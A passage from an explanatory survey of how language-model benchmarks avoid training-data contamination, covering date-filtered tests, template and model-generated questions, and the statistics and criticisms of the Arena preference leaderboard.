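If 30 problems appear each month and B's cutoff was four months ago, 120 problems are clean for both A and B. If the tester adds a third model whose data ends in September, only October's 30 problems are clean for all three. Each new model can therefore shrink the set of problems on which all the models can be compared, and the set grows again only as new problems appear.

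Testing models on questions from the same period may still favour the model with the later cutoff, because its training data covers more recent events. This hardly matters for contest mathematics, but it can matter in medicine. In a pilot for LiveClin, GPT-5's accuracy was up to 45.0% on cases published before its cutoff and nearly 10 percentage points lower on cases published afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to both contamination and outdated knowledge, but the pilot does not separate the two.

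The scoring rule also makes the drop look large. A model gets credit for a LiveClin case only if it answers every question correctly, and a case has 4.69 questions on average. If the answers within a case were independent, a fall in single-question accuracy from about 84% to 80% would lower case accuracy from 45% to 35%.

### Scoring the prediction of new text

Base models are hard to test with questions because they have learned to predict text but have had little or no training in following instructions. A base model may fail an exam question that it has the knowledge to answer. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, September 2026) instead measures how well base models predict newly published text.

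A model reads a document one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability for each possible next token. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, it costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and 1/8 costs three. The cost of a document s is the sum over its tokens:

B(s) = −Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

This is the length to which an ideal compression program could shrink the document by using the model's predictions. Tan and colleagues divide it by the original size to get the compression rate. If the document has n bytes, and so 8n bits, the rate is

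CR(s) = 100 × B(s) / 8n.

A text of 1,000 bytes takes up 8,000 bits. A model that compresses it to 480 bits has a compression rate of 6%. A lower rate means better prediction.

Tan and colleagues ran 80 models on the same 7,000 samples of text from July 2026, 500 from each of 14 categories. Among the 25 models in the main results, Gemma-4-31B had the best (lowest) average rate, 6.00%, followed by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base at 6.24%. On the five categories of scientific papers, the Qwen model did slightly better than Gemma (6.21% against 6.29%). So the ranking depends on the mix of texts, just as rankings in LiveBench depend on the mix of tasks.

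The method needs no answer key or judge, and every token counts towards the score, so 7,000 samples give far more measurements than 7,000 questions would. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide. It also measures prediction rather than problem solving, although models with lower rates on technical text tended to score higher on MMLU.

Rates from different months are not directly comparable, because one month's text may be easier to predict than another's. Gemma's rate, for example, was 9.17% on English fiction and 3.16% on C++ code. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that recently published text may repeat text a model was trained on. A programmer may paste an old function into a new file, and a news article may quote an old speech. Tan and colleagues filter out near-duplicates, but they can't compare their samples with every model's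 private training data.

### How stable scores and rankings are between versions

If a new version of a test is a good replacement for the old one, models trained on neither should score about the same on both and rank in the same order. Two tests from 2026 provide evidence on this.

*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images. Software searches for images uploaded within the past year that match the tasks in the original test. Language models then write the questions, and other software checks the answers. This process produced 5,900 new items. In samples that the researchers checked by hand, about 96% of the answers were correct.

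They ran six models on both tests and found a rank correlation of 0.83, which they describe as stable. Six models give this value if three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places, or if one model moves past two others. When they treated each model's score on each type of task as a separate data point, the correlation was only 0.43. The overall order is therefore roughly stable, but six models are too few to show much more.

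Liu and colleagues also built a version with Qwen models in place of GPT in task specification and image collection. The top three models changed order:

| Model | Version built with GPT | Version built with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.10% (1st) | 79.97% (3rd) |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.04% (2nd) | 80.81% (2nd) |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.41% (3rd) | 82.45% (1st) |

If the second version is about as large as the first, the standard error of each score is about half a point, so chance probably doesn't explain changes of 2 to 3 points. The software used to build a version can evidently affect which model wins. Qwen3-VL came first on the version it helped to build, so models might have an advantage on items they selected.

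Liu and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers to original and reworded questions. Higher confidence on the original wording can be a sign of memorization. The average difference was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new version, which is still statistically significant. If the model had not seen the new questions, something other than memorization must have caused the difference on the new version, and it may also have caused about half of the difference on MMBench.

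LiveClin appears much more stable. It compared nine models on three sets of cases, from the first half of 2025, July and August, and the models ranked in the same order each time. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | January–June | July | August | Change from July to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 36.8% | 34.1% | −2.7 points |
| InternVL-3.5 | 34.4% | 35.8% | 33.0% | −2.8 points |
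| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7% | 35.1% | 32.3% | −2.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3% | 28.7% | 26.0% | −2.7 points |
| HuatuoGPT-V | 9.2% | 10.5% | 8.0% | −2.5 points |

These changes are surprisingly uniform. All nine models gained 1.3 or 1.4 points in July and lost between 2.5 and 2.8 in August. Harder cases in August would lower every score, but a model that solves 10% of cases should lose far fewer points than one that solves 37%. Chance should also affect each model differently. Even with 1,407 cases in each set, the standard error of a score near 35% would be about 1.3 points, yet Gemini stayed exactly 0.7 points behind InternVL all three times. Independent samples of cases would rarely produce such a pattern, so until someone explains it, the table is weak evidence that LiveClin's rankings are stable.

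### Limits of the date filter

Filtering by date depends on a training cutoff that outsiders usually can't verify. A developer may not publish one, or may give the date for the main training run and then fine-tune the model on newer data. If the stated cutoff is March but the fine-tuning data runs to August, five months of supposedly clean questions may be contaminated. Testers can use the release date instead, as SWE-rebench does, but they then have to wait longer for enough questions. An item's date can also mislead. MMBench-Live uses each image's upload date, but people upload old photographs. Forecasting questions avoid most of these problems because their answers don't exist yet when the model responds.

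A new problem can also rest on an old idea. Contest authors work with a limited set of techniques, so a problem about paying with coins may need the same algorithm as an older one about filling boxes. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates for most CodeForces items, which suggests that such overlap may be common. The overlap inflates a score if the test is meant to measure original reasoning, but not if it is meant to predict success in the next contest.

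Sources also change in difficulty, for example when a contest gets new authors. An older model can help detect this if its cutoff comes before both of the periods being compared. Suppose a new model scores 70% on problems from before its cutoff and 58% on later ones, while an older model that trained on neither set falls from 50% to 43%. Harder questions would then explain about 7 points of the new model's 12-point drop, leaving 5 for contamination or chance. This assumes that the harder questions affect both models equally, which is only approximately true.

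Finally, a strict window often leaves few questions. If a model solves 24 of 30 problems, its score is 80%, with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073,

or 7.3 points. The usual 95% range runs from about 66% to 94%. If a second model gets a different 30 problems of the same difficulty, the standard error of the gap between them is about 10 points, so a lead of 15 points could easily be luck. Running each model several times on the same problems evens out its random variation from one attempt to the next, but it doesn't make 30 problems more representative. To reduce the standard error to 2 points, a tester needs 400 problems. The AIME produces 30 a year, so that would take more than 13 years.

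## Questions generated by templates, programs and language models

A generator can make 400 new problems in seconds. It can make them on the day of the test, so the tester doesn't need to know when a model's training data ended. But the tester has to make sure that the answer keys are right and that the new problems are no harder than the old ones.

### Templates with slots

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, into templates. In one item, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, and the model has to work out the price of a 60-minute call. A template replaces the numbers with slots. With prices a and b, a price change after t minutes and a call of L minutes, the answer is

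cost = a × t + b × (L − t),

which gives $31 here. The template also sets conditions on the numbers. L has to be larger than t, for example, and many other templates need numbers that divide evenly.

Software checked that the original numbers met each template's conditions and gave the original answer. People then read 10 samples from every template. Adding clauses makes a question harder. For example, one added clause lowers the price of the call again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second gives a 25% discount on bills above $10, so the call costs $18. Accuracy fell as the number of clauses grew.

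Mirzadeh and colleagues ran 25 models on 50 sets of 100 questions, where each set had one question from each of 100 templates. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by around 15. They regard these gaps as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone can produce gaps this large. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, the standard error of its score on 100 questions is 4 points, and its best and worst scores on 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart (less if some questions are much easier than others).

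### Programs that build the whole problem

A template always needs the same solution steps. DyVal, a reasoning test from 2024, generates the steps as well. As Chen and colleagues describe it, a program draws a random directed acyclic graph, which is a network of values joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. Fixed rules turn the graph into sentences, and the model has to find the value of the root, the node where the calculation ends. A small item of this kind could read:

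A is 4, B is 7 and C is 2. D is the sum of A and B. E is D times C. F is E minus A. What is F?

The program works out D = 11, E = 22 and F = 18 while it builds the problem, so the answer key is correct as long as the program is. The tester makes the item harder by adding nodes or arrows. Other generators work similarly. NPHardEval draws random graphs and has the model find the shortest round trip, and S3Eval fills tables with random data and has the model carry out random database queries.

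These programs rarely produce the same problem twice, but they only work for tasks that a program can both generate and solve. A high score on DyVal shows that a model can follow a long chain of calculations, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can reason about a contract or a diagnosis.

### Changes to code that keep its meaning

A program can also alter existing items. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (NeurIPS 2025), Guan, Yuan and colleagues rewrote the code in existing benchmarks without changing what it does. They renamed variables, replaced constants with arithmetic expressions (5 became 7 − 2), turned `for` loops into `while` loops and added conditions that are always true. In one item, models had to predict the output of a short function that works on a list of lists. GPT-4o mini answered correctly when the variable was named `lists`, but gave a single number instead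 of a list when it was named `var1`. DeepSeek V3 answered both versions correctly.

Single changes barely affected the ranking of the ten models, but combinations of three changes altered it. The effect was clearest for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on CodeNet, where the task is to translate Python programs into Java.

| Model | Original code | New loops, constants and names | New conditions, constants and names |
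|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92.70% | 58.21% | 63.66% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 86.30% | 58.93% | 69.89% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 84.10% | 40.71% | 73.55% |

Guan and colleagues suggest that contamination may have distorted the original order. The new orders are weak evidence for that because they rest on few programs. The scores count only programs that allow every change, and a program without a loop can't get a new one. The middle column is consistent with 56 programs and five answers each, which would put the 14B model ahead of the 32B model by two answers in 280. The last column is consistent with 93 programs. In that column, the smallest model leads the largest by 9.9 points, or about 1.5 standard errors if the five answers to a program count as one observation. A third combination (loops, conditions and constants) gave the original order.

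A separate experiment provides better evidence that the method works against memorization. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict the output of code. The model's score on the original items roughly tripled, but its score on items with new loops, constants and names hardly changed. They did not test a model that had trained on altered programs.

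### Language models as question writers

Language models can write questions on almost any subject. The simplest approach is to have one rewrite old items. The ITD method, for example, looks for items that seem contaminated and has a model reword them at the same difficulty. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded copies also raises scores, so a reworded question may still favour a model that trained on the original.

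*LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) built a reading test from newly published texts. Scientific papers, BBC news and descriptions of GitHub projects, all from one week in July 2023, yielded 6,899 questions. Software looks for key statements in each text, such as a paper's reason for measuring loss (it is less noisy than the alternatives). GPT-4 extracts the reason as the answer key and replaces the sentence with a placeholder indicating only that the paper gives a reason at this point. GPT-4 then writes a question about the reason, and the model under test has to infer the answer from the rest of the passage.

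Annotators checked 783 of the questions. In 4.5%, the answer key was unfaithful to the passage, usually because GPT-4 had added information from its prior knowledge. In 5.7%, the question could not be answered once the key sentence was removed. If no question had both faults, about 10% were faulty. Unfaithful keys were most common for GitHub projects (17 of 161 questions, against 12 of 402 for scientific papers). Models sometimes guessed the expected answer to an unanswerable question, such as the meaning of a technical term, which is evidence of prior knowledge rather than careful reading.

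Liang, Yu and colleagues describe ArxivRoll in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* It also starts from new papers, but it cuts up their text instead of asking about it. One type of item shuffles four sentences and offers four possible orders. In an example about the layers of a neural network, the sentence that introduces two parts of a layer has to come before the one that describes the first part. In other items, the model has to say where removed sentences belong or what comes next. Liang and colleagues plan a new set every six months. They keep each set secret until they have tested the models, then publish it and mark it as expired.

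*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) generates a test from only a one-line description of a task. A "teacher" model lists the ways questions should vary, writes a scoring guide and then writes the questions. For a test on drug interactions, the teacher chose four levels of severity, two mechanisms and four types of patient, which makes 32 combinations. The test had 40 questions, enough for at least one per combination.

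When assigned a moderate drug interaction in a pregnant patient, the teacher wrote a question about a pregnant woman taking lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder, with oral contraceptives. The question fits the assignment, but the patient is implausible because a pregnant woman has no reason to take contraceptives. A tester would need someone with medical knowledge to notice such faults.

### Criteria for judging a generator

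Chen and colleagues propose measures for comparing generators. In the table, Dᵢ is version i of the test, with inputs Xᵢ and answer keys Yᵢ. D is the seed set, Tᵢ is the transformation that produces version i, and E is an average over versions or pairs of versions.

| Criterion | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | E[S(Yᵢ, G(Xᵢ))] | Agreement between the answer keys and G, a trusted source such as an expert |
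| Scalability | E[size(Dᵢ) / (size(D) × Cost(Tᵢ))] | New items per seed item and unit of cost |
| Collision rate | E[size(Dᵢ ∩ Dⱼ) / size(D)], i ≠ j | Share of items that two versions have in common |
| Stability of complexity | Var(Ψ(Dᵢ)) | How much complexity, measured by Ψ, varies between versions (less is better) |
| External diversity | E[Θ(Dᵢ, D)] | Difference between a version and the seed set, measured by Θ |
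| Internal diversity | E[Θ(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)], i ≠ j | Difference between two versions |

They add interpretability but give no formula for it. People who can follow the rules that produce the items can check those rules instead of every item.

Few generators do well on every criterion. Chen and colleagues give GSM-Symbolic no credit for scalability, and people did have to prepare and check each of its templates. They give LatestEval none for stable complexity or diversity. Measuring correctness also takes a lot of work when a language model writes the questions, because the trusted source G is usually a person who has to read them.

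### How often two versions repeat

Suppose a template has three slots, which can be filled with 10 names, 20 prices and 50 quantities. It can produce 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000 instances. If a tester independently draws 1,000 of them for each of two versions, each item in the second version has a 1,000/10,000 = 10% chance of also being in the first. The collision rate is therefore 10%, or about 100 shared items.

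The overlap grows as the tester publishes more versions. After five, about 41% of the items in a sixth version (1 − 0.9⁵) can be expected to be public already. A model that normally solves 70% of the items but has memorized all the public ones would score about 82% on that version.

Chen and colleagues also count "repeat trials", the number of versions needed to reproduce every item in an earlier version. For this template, the number would be about 70.

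Counting exact matches also understates the problem. If Anna buys 12 apples at $3 in one version and Ben buys 12 apples at $3 in the next, the items differ but the calculation is the same. The template has only 20 × 50 = 1,000 different calculations. The chance that the first version contains a given calculation under at least one of the 10 names is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so about 65% of the items in the second version repeat a calculation from the first.

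More names would therefore add instances but not much novelty. *LPDS* (2026), which reuses the GSM-Symbolic templates, extends the lists of names and objects but keeps the original number ranges. Wider ranges would produce more new sums but also make the arithmetic harder.

Apartsin and Aperstein compared 400 CoEval-generated questions with 491 items from public benchmarks and found no 13-word sequence that appeared in both sets. Such a search would miss a benchmark question that had been reworded.

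### Random seeds

A computer program usually gets its "random" choices from a formula. The formula starts from a number called the seed and produces a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. With seed 4821, the phone template might always produce a 45-minute call first and an 80-minute call second.

If a tester publishes the seed, the settings and the exact version of the code, anyone can recreate every question and rerun the test. The code version matters because a small update can change the whole sequence of questions. The seed should stay secret until every model has answered, since a developer who has it can generate the test in advance. Testers can use one seed to give every model the same fresh questions, or a different seed for each model to give them separate ones.

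A seed is less useful when a commercial language model writes the questions, because the provider may change or withdraw the model. The tester therefore has to save the generated questions.

Scores should also be similar from one seed to the next. Liang and colleagues generated an ArxivRoll set 32 times from the same papers, and the scores of Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of less than 1 point. This is a weak test of stability, because the model was close to guessing, and a model that guesses gets stable scores whatever the questions are. In their main results, it put 22.9% of the computer science passages in the right order, while random choice among four options would give 25%.

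### Training on the generator

A secret seed protects the questions but not the pattern they share. If the phone template is public, a developer can generate 100,000 phone problems with other seeds and train a model on them. The model then does well on any new seed, because every problem is solved the same way. Chen and colleagues list this narrow form of training on the test task as a risk of public generators.

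Comparing a model's scores on old and new seeds can reveal that it has memorized particular questions, but not that it has trained on the public templates, which raises both scores. To detect that training, the tester would need unpublished templates of similar difficulty. If the model does much worse on those, it has probably practised on the public ones.

An experiment by Apartsin and Aperstein illustrates both memorization and practice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, until it had memorized 200 public questions from SciQ, a science test. They then compared it with GPT-4o mini on those questions and 100 others.

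| Model | 200 memorized questions | 100 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B before fine-tuning | 62.5% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model beats GPT-4o mini by 15.5 points on the memorized questions, but GPT-4o mini leads by 7 points on the 100 fresh ones. Apartsin and Aperstein conclude that fresh questions correct the ranking. The experiment clearly shows that memorization can put a weak model first, but the corrected order is less certain because the 7-point lead is only about 1.2 standard errors.

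Fine-tuning also raised the small model's score on the fresh questions from 53% to 74%, a gain of about three standard errors, so the model had learned something that carried over to other questions of the same kind. The experiment did not test CoEval's generator, because the fresh questions appear to be other SciQ questions that the researchers had held back.

### Harder questions mistaken for contamination

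A lower score on generated questions may only mean that the questions are harder. The best-studied case is GSM-Symbolic. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the 100 original questions was on the high side of the scores on the 50 new sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. They also suggest, more broadly, that language models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the open-weight models. Their analysis allows for the fact that 50 variants of one question are not independent evidence. If results on variants of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the 5,000 new items carry only as much information as

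5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196

independent ones. With this taken into account, the change in score was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the generated questions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so a question with the numbers 12 and 350 gets 1.08 + 2.54 = 3.62. After they controlled for this measure, the drop remained significant for only four of the eight models. When the models wrote code to do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

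This does not rule out contamination, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points can easily fail to reach statistical significance. For two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All the models they tested had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

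Chen and colleagues' stability criterion would not detect such a shift. If all 50 sets are harder than the original by the same amount, the variance between them is zero. A tester also needs to compare the average complexity of the new sets with that of the original, E[Ψ(Dᵢ)] − Ψ(D).

The code experiments by Guan and colleagues have a similar problem. If memorized text were the main reason for the lower scores, the changes that alter the text most should reduce scores the most, but the opposite happened on CRUXEval. Renaming variables left the code with a BLEU similarity to the original of 41 to 43 (BLEU measures text overlap on a scale up to 100), and every model outside the StarCoder2 family lost less than 3 points. Replacing constants with sums altered the text less, leaving a similarity of 70, but the same models lost 9 to 25 points.

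Sums add a calculation to the task, which may explain much of the difference. The two scores also cover different sets of programs, since the original score includes all 800 items and the score with new constants includes only the 455 that had suitable constants. Scoring the original versions of those 455 items would separate the effect of changing the constants from the effect of selecting the items.

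With ArxivRoll, the format of the answer may be to blame. Liang and colleagues measure overestimation with a "rugged score", which for a public test score P and a private test score C on the same subject is built from

2 × (P − C) / (P + C).

A model that scores 80% on the public test and 25% on the private one gets a rugged score of 1.05. But several models scored far below 25% on four-option items, which is hard to explain by lack of ability. Qwen3-14B ordered 4.7% of the computer science passages correctly, while the smaller Qwen3-8B ordered 31.0% correctly. The evaluators cut answers off at 50 tokens and required an exact match, so a model that explains its reasoning first may be cut off before it answers. If such failures reduce the private score from 25% to 5%, the rugged score rises from 1.05 to 1.76, even though the model has not "cheated" any more than before.

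### Models related to the question writer

A language model may write questions that suit itself or other models from the same developer. GPT-4 helped write LatestEval, apparently also judged the answers, and scored highest. The other models tested were GPT-3.5 and three much smaller open models, so GPT-4 would probably have scored highest anyway, and the result can't show whether it had an advantage.

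In CoEval, judges from several developers score the answers, and a tester can exclude any judge from the same developer as the model under test. Apartsin and Aperstein estimated how much GPT-4o mini favoured itself as a judge. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, they found a difference of +0.04 in clinical reasoning and −0.04 in both law and drug interactions. Excluding judges from the tested model's developer changed no rankings. These checks cover only the scoring. The model that writes the questions can still produce topics and wording that suit related models, which may explain why Qwen3-VL did better on the version of MMBench-Live that Qwen models helped to build.

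A tester can measure how much the question writer affects a comparison by having models from different developers write equal shares of the questions. Suppose model A leads model B by 6 points on questions A wrote, and trails by 2 points on questions B wrote. A's lead therefore changes by 8 points depending on which model wrote the questions. At success rates of around 70%, the tester would need about 500 questions from each writer for an 8-point difference to reach two standard errors.

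## Prompts written by users, with a different set for each model

Chatbot users constantly write new questions about things they want to know. The best-known test built on such questions is Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. Researchers at UC Berkeley and other universities started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

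### How one comparison works

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types any prompt, such as a request for a polite letter to a noisy neighbour. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can vote for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad", or keep chatting with both models until one is clearly better. The site reveals the names only after the vote and discards conversations in which a name appears earlier, because a voter who knows the names may vote for a brand.

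There is no answer key. The visitor is the judge, and the scoring rule is whatever that visitor happens to value.

Both models in a comparison get the same prompt, but each model answers a different set of prompts overall. For example, if A and B answer the letter request, B and C answer a question about a spreadsheet, and A and C answer a request for a joke, each pair shares only one prompt. Arena therefore works like a shared fresh set within each comparison but like separate inputs across the leaderboard, which reduces precision somewhat.

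### The Bradley-Terry model

A model's share of wins is a poor basis for ranking, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too good. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor i a strength πᵢ. The probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

so the odds that i beats j are πᵢ / πⱼ.

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 70 of 100. The odds are 60/40 = 1.5 for A over B and 70/30 ≈ 2.33 for B over C. To get the odds for A over C, multiply them:

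πA / πC = 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5.

The model predicts that A beats C with probability 3.5 / 4.5, or about 78%, although nobody has compared the two directly. The 95% range for this prediction is about 66% to 86%, which is wider than the range of about 6 points either way that 200 votes between A and C would give.

When there are hundreds of models, software finds the strengths that make all the recorded votes most likely. Arena reports these strengths on a scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote. A is about 70 points above B, and B is 147 points above C.

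The leaders are much closer than that. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Gemini 4 Carbon first in mid-November with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Neon third with 1513. With a 14-point lead, voters should prefer Carbon's answer to Neon's about 52% of the time. Only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth. Since November 2025, Arena has shown, next to each model's rank, the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

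### What the formula needs

Comparisons have to connect all the models. If A and B were compared only with each other, and C and D only with each other, no calculation could place A relative to C. However the models are divided into two groups, each group also has to win at least one comparison against the other. If one group won every comparison, the votes would set no upper limit on the gap between the groups.

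The second requirement is that prompts are assigned to models at random. If C received mostly programming questions, its score would largely reflect its programming ability. Pairs of models don't have to appear equally often, though. Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed some pairs more often, mainly those whose order was still uncertain, and gave each vote a weight of 1/P, where P is the probability of drawing that pair. A vote on a pair that appears twice as often therefore counts half as much.

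Finally, preferences have to fit a single scale. Suppose voters compare A and C directly, and A wins only 65 of 100 votes instead of the predicted 78. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results. The best fit gives A a 55% chance against B, B a 65% chance against C, and A a 70% chance against C, missing each observed result by about 5 points. Such a mismatch can easily happen if, for example, C is weak at most things but good at jokes. A single score then describes an average over whatever mix of prompts the visitors wrote.

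### Private variants

The most detailed criticism of Arena comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues found that some developers tested many unreleased variants of a model on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result, as it does on a fixed benchmark. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures are inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20.

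Arena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the critics had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Arena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. It added that any developer could test several variants, and that it had published its policy in March 2024.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of the gain due to luck. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants will on average score about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes, Arena's minimum for listing a model, the best of 27 such variants would on average score about 22 points too high. That would be enough to change the order at the top, but only until new votes dilute the lucky ones.

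Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine models in between.

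New votes don't remove a gap of that second kind, if it is real. A developer who tries 27 variants learns which one Arena's voters like best, while a rival with one attempt does not. Arena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the public may not get the variant that voters like best. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta's leading Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the ordinary version did significantly worse.

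Arena later tightened some of its rules. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires developers who want a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. The policy does not include two stronger measures that Singh and colleagues had asked for: publication of every private score and a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time. Developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like.

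### Unequal sampling and access to prompts

Arena also showed some models far more often than others. In early 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small company, appeared in more than 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of all the data, and that 83 open-weight models together received about 30%.

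Arena answered that open models accounted for 40.9% of the leaderboard's data, and that the critics' figure of 8.8% left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and their combined total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

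Unequal sampling does little harm to the scores because the weights correct for it. A model with fewer votes has a wider margin of error, but the difference is small once there are plenty of votes. In early September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Opus 4.6 with 72,099 votes and a margin of error of 4 points, and Claude Fable 5 with 27,189 votes and a margin of 5.

Access to users' prompts may be the larger advantage. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees all the prompts the model receives and can train on them. To estimate how much this helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned one small model on three mixtures of data and compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena.

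| Share of Arena data in the training mixture | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Arena objected that a language model, not people, had judged the answers, so the experiment measured nothing about the live leaderboard. That objection was fair in 2025, but in October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on 5 million Arena votes combined with scores from written criteria, and that this took the model to second place on the live image leaderboard. Training on Arena's data can evidently raise a model's Arena rank. The gain isn't necessarily a distortion, because the training may also make the model better for people who want what Arena's voters want.

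### Retired models

Arena retires old models, and Singh and colleagues found that it had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its score, but the mix of prompts continues to change. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but was retired early, its score would barely reflect that.

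Singh and colleagues simulated this with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Halfway through, the prompts shifted from the first kind to the second. Removing D at that point changed the final ranking. The weights can't correct this because they apply only to votes people cast. The simulated models' win rates probably change far more between tasks than real models' do, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on Arena.

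In response, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records an improved weighting scheme from July 2025 that gives less weight to pairs with many votes. The change widened the margins of error and produced more ties.

### Repeated and easy prompts

Some prompts written by users repeat earlier ones, so they are not fresh inputs. Singh and colleagues studied 197,217 short conversations that Cohere's models had received through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within each month cut the number of conversations by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer who has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts that will be used to test models the next month.

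Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 and interprets the same facts more favourably. About 75% of each day's prompts differed clearly from anything on earlier days, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. Many repeats were harmless, like "hi" in various languages (2.1% of the data), or came from one person trying the same prompt on several pairs of models. Others were favourite trick questions, such as how many r's there are in "strawberry", which spread whenever a developer released a new model. The two analyses measure similarity differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but both found that most prompts are new.

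Trick questions are the easiest to prepare for. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many copies of its most frequent prompts it keeps, which removes about 10% of all votes.

Easy prompts are a more difficult problem, because two strong models will both answer "hi" well and the vote gives almost no information about either. In November 2025, Arena added a separate ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts that require the most specific, expert-level reasoning, and it reports clearer differences between models on those prompts.

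### Votes swayed by style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly laid out. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes a way to adjust for this. The usual calculation predicts each vote from the difference in strength between the two models. LMSYS added four differences in style, namely length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With β for the logarithm of a model's strength, the chance that A beats B becomes

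P = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)).

Each z measures one difference in style, and the software estimates each γ from the votes together with the strengths. For length, z starts from

(length A − length B) / (length A + length B),

so 40 words against 20 counts as a big difference and 520 against 500 as a small one. LMSYS then puts all four measures on a common scale.

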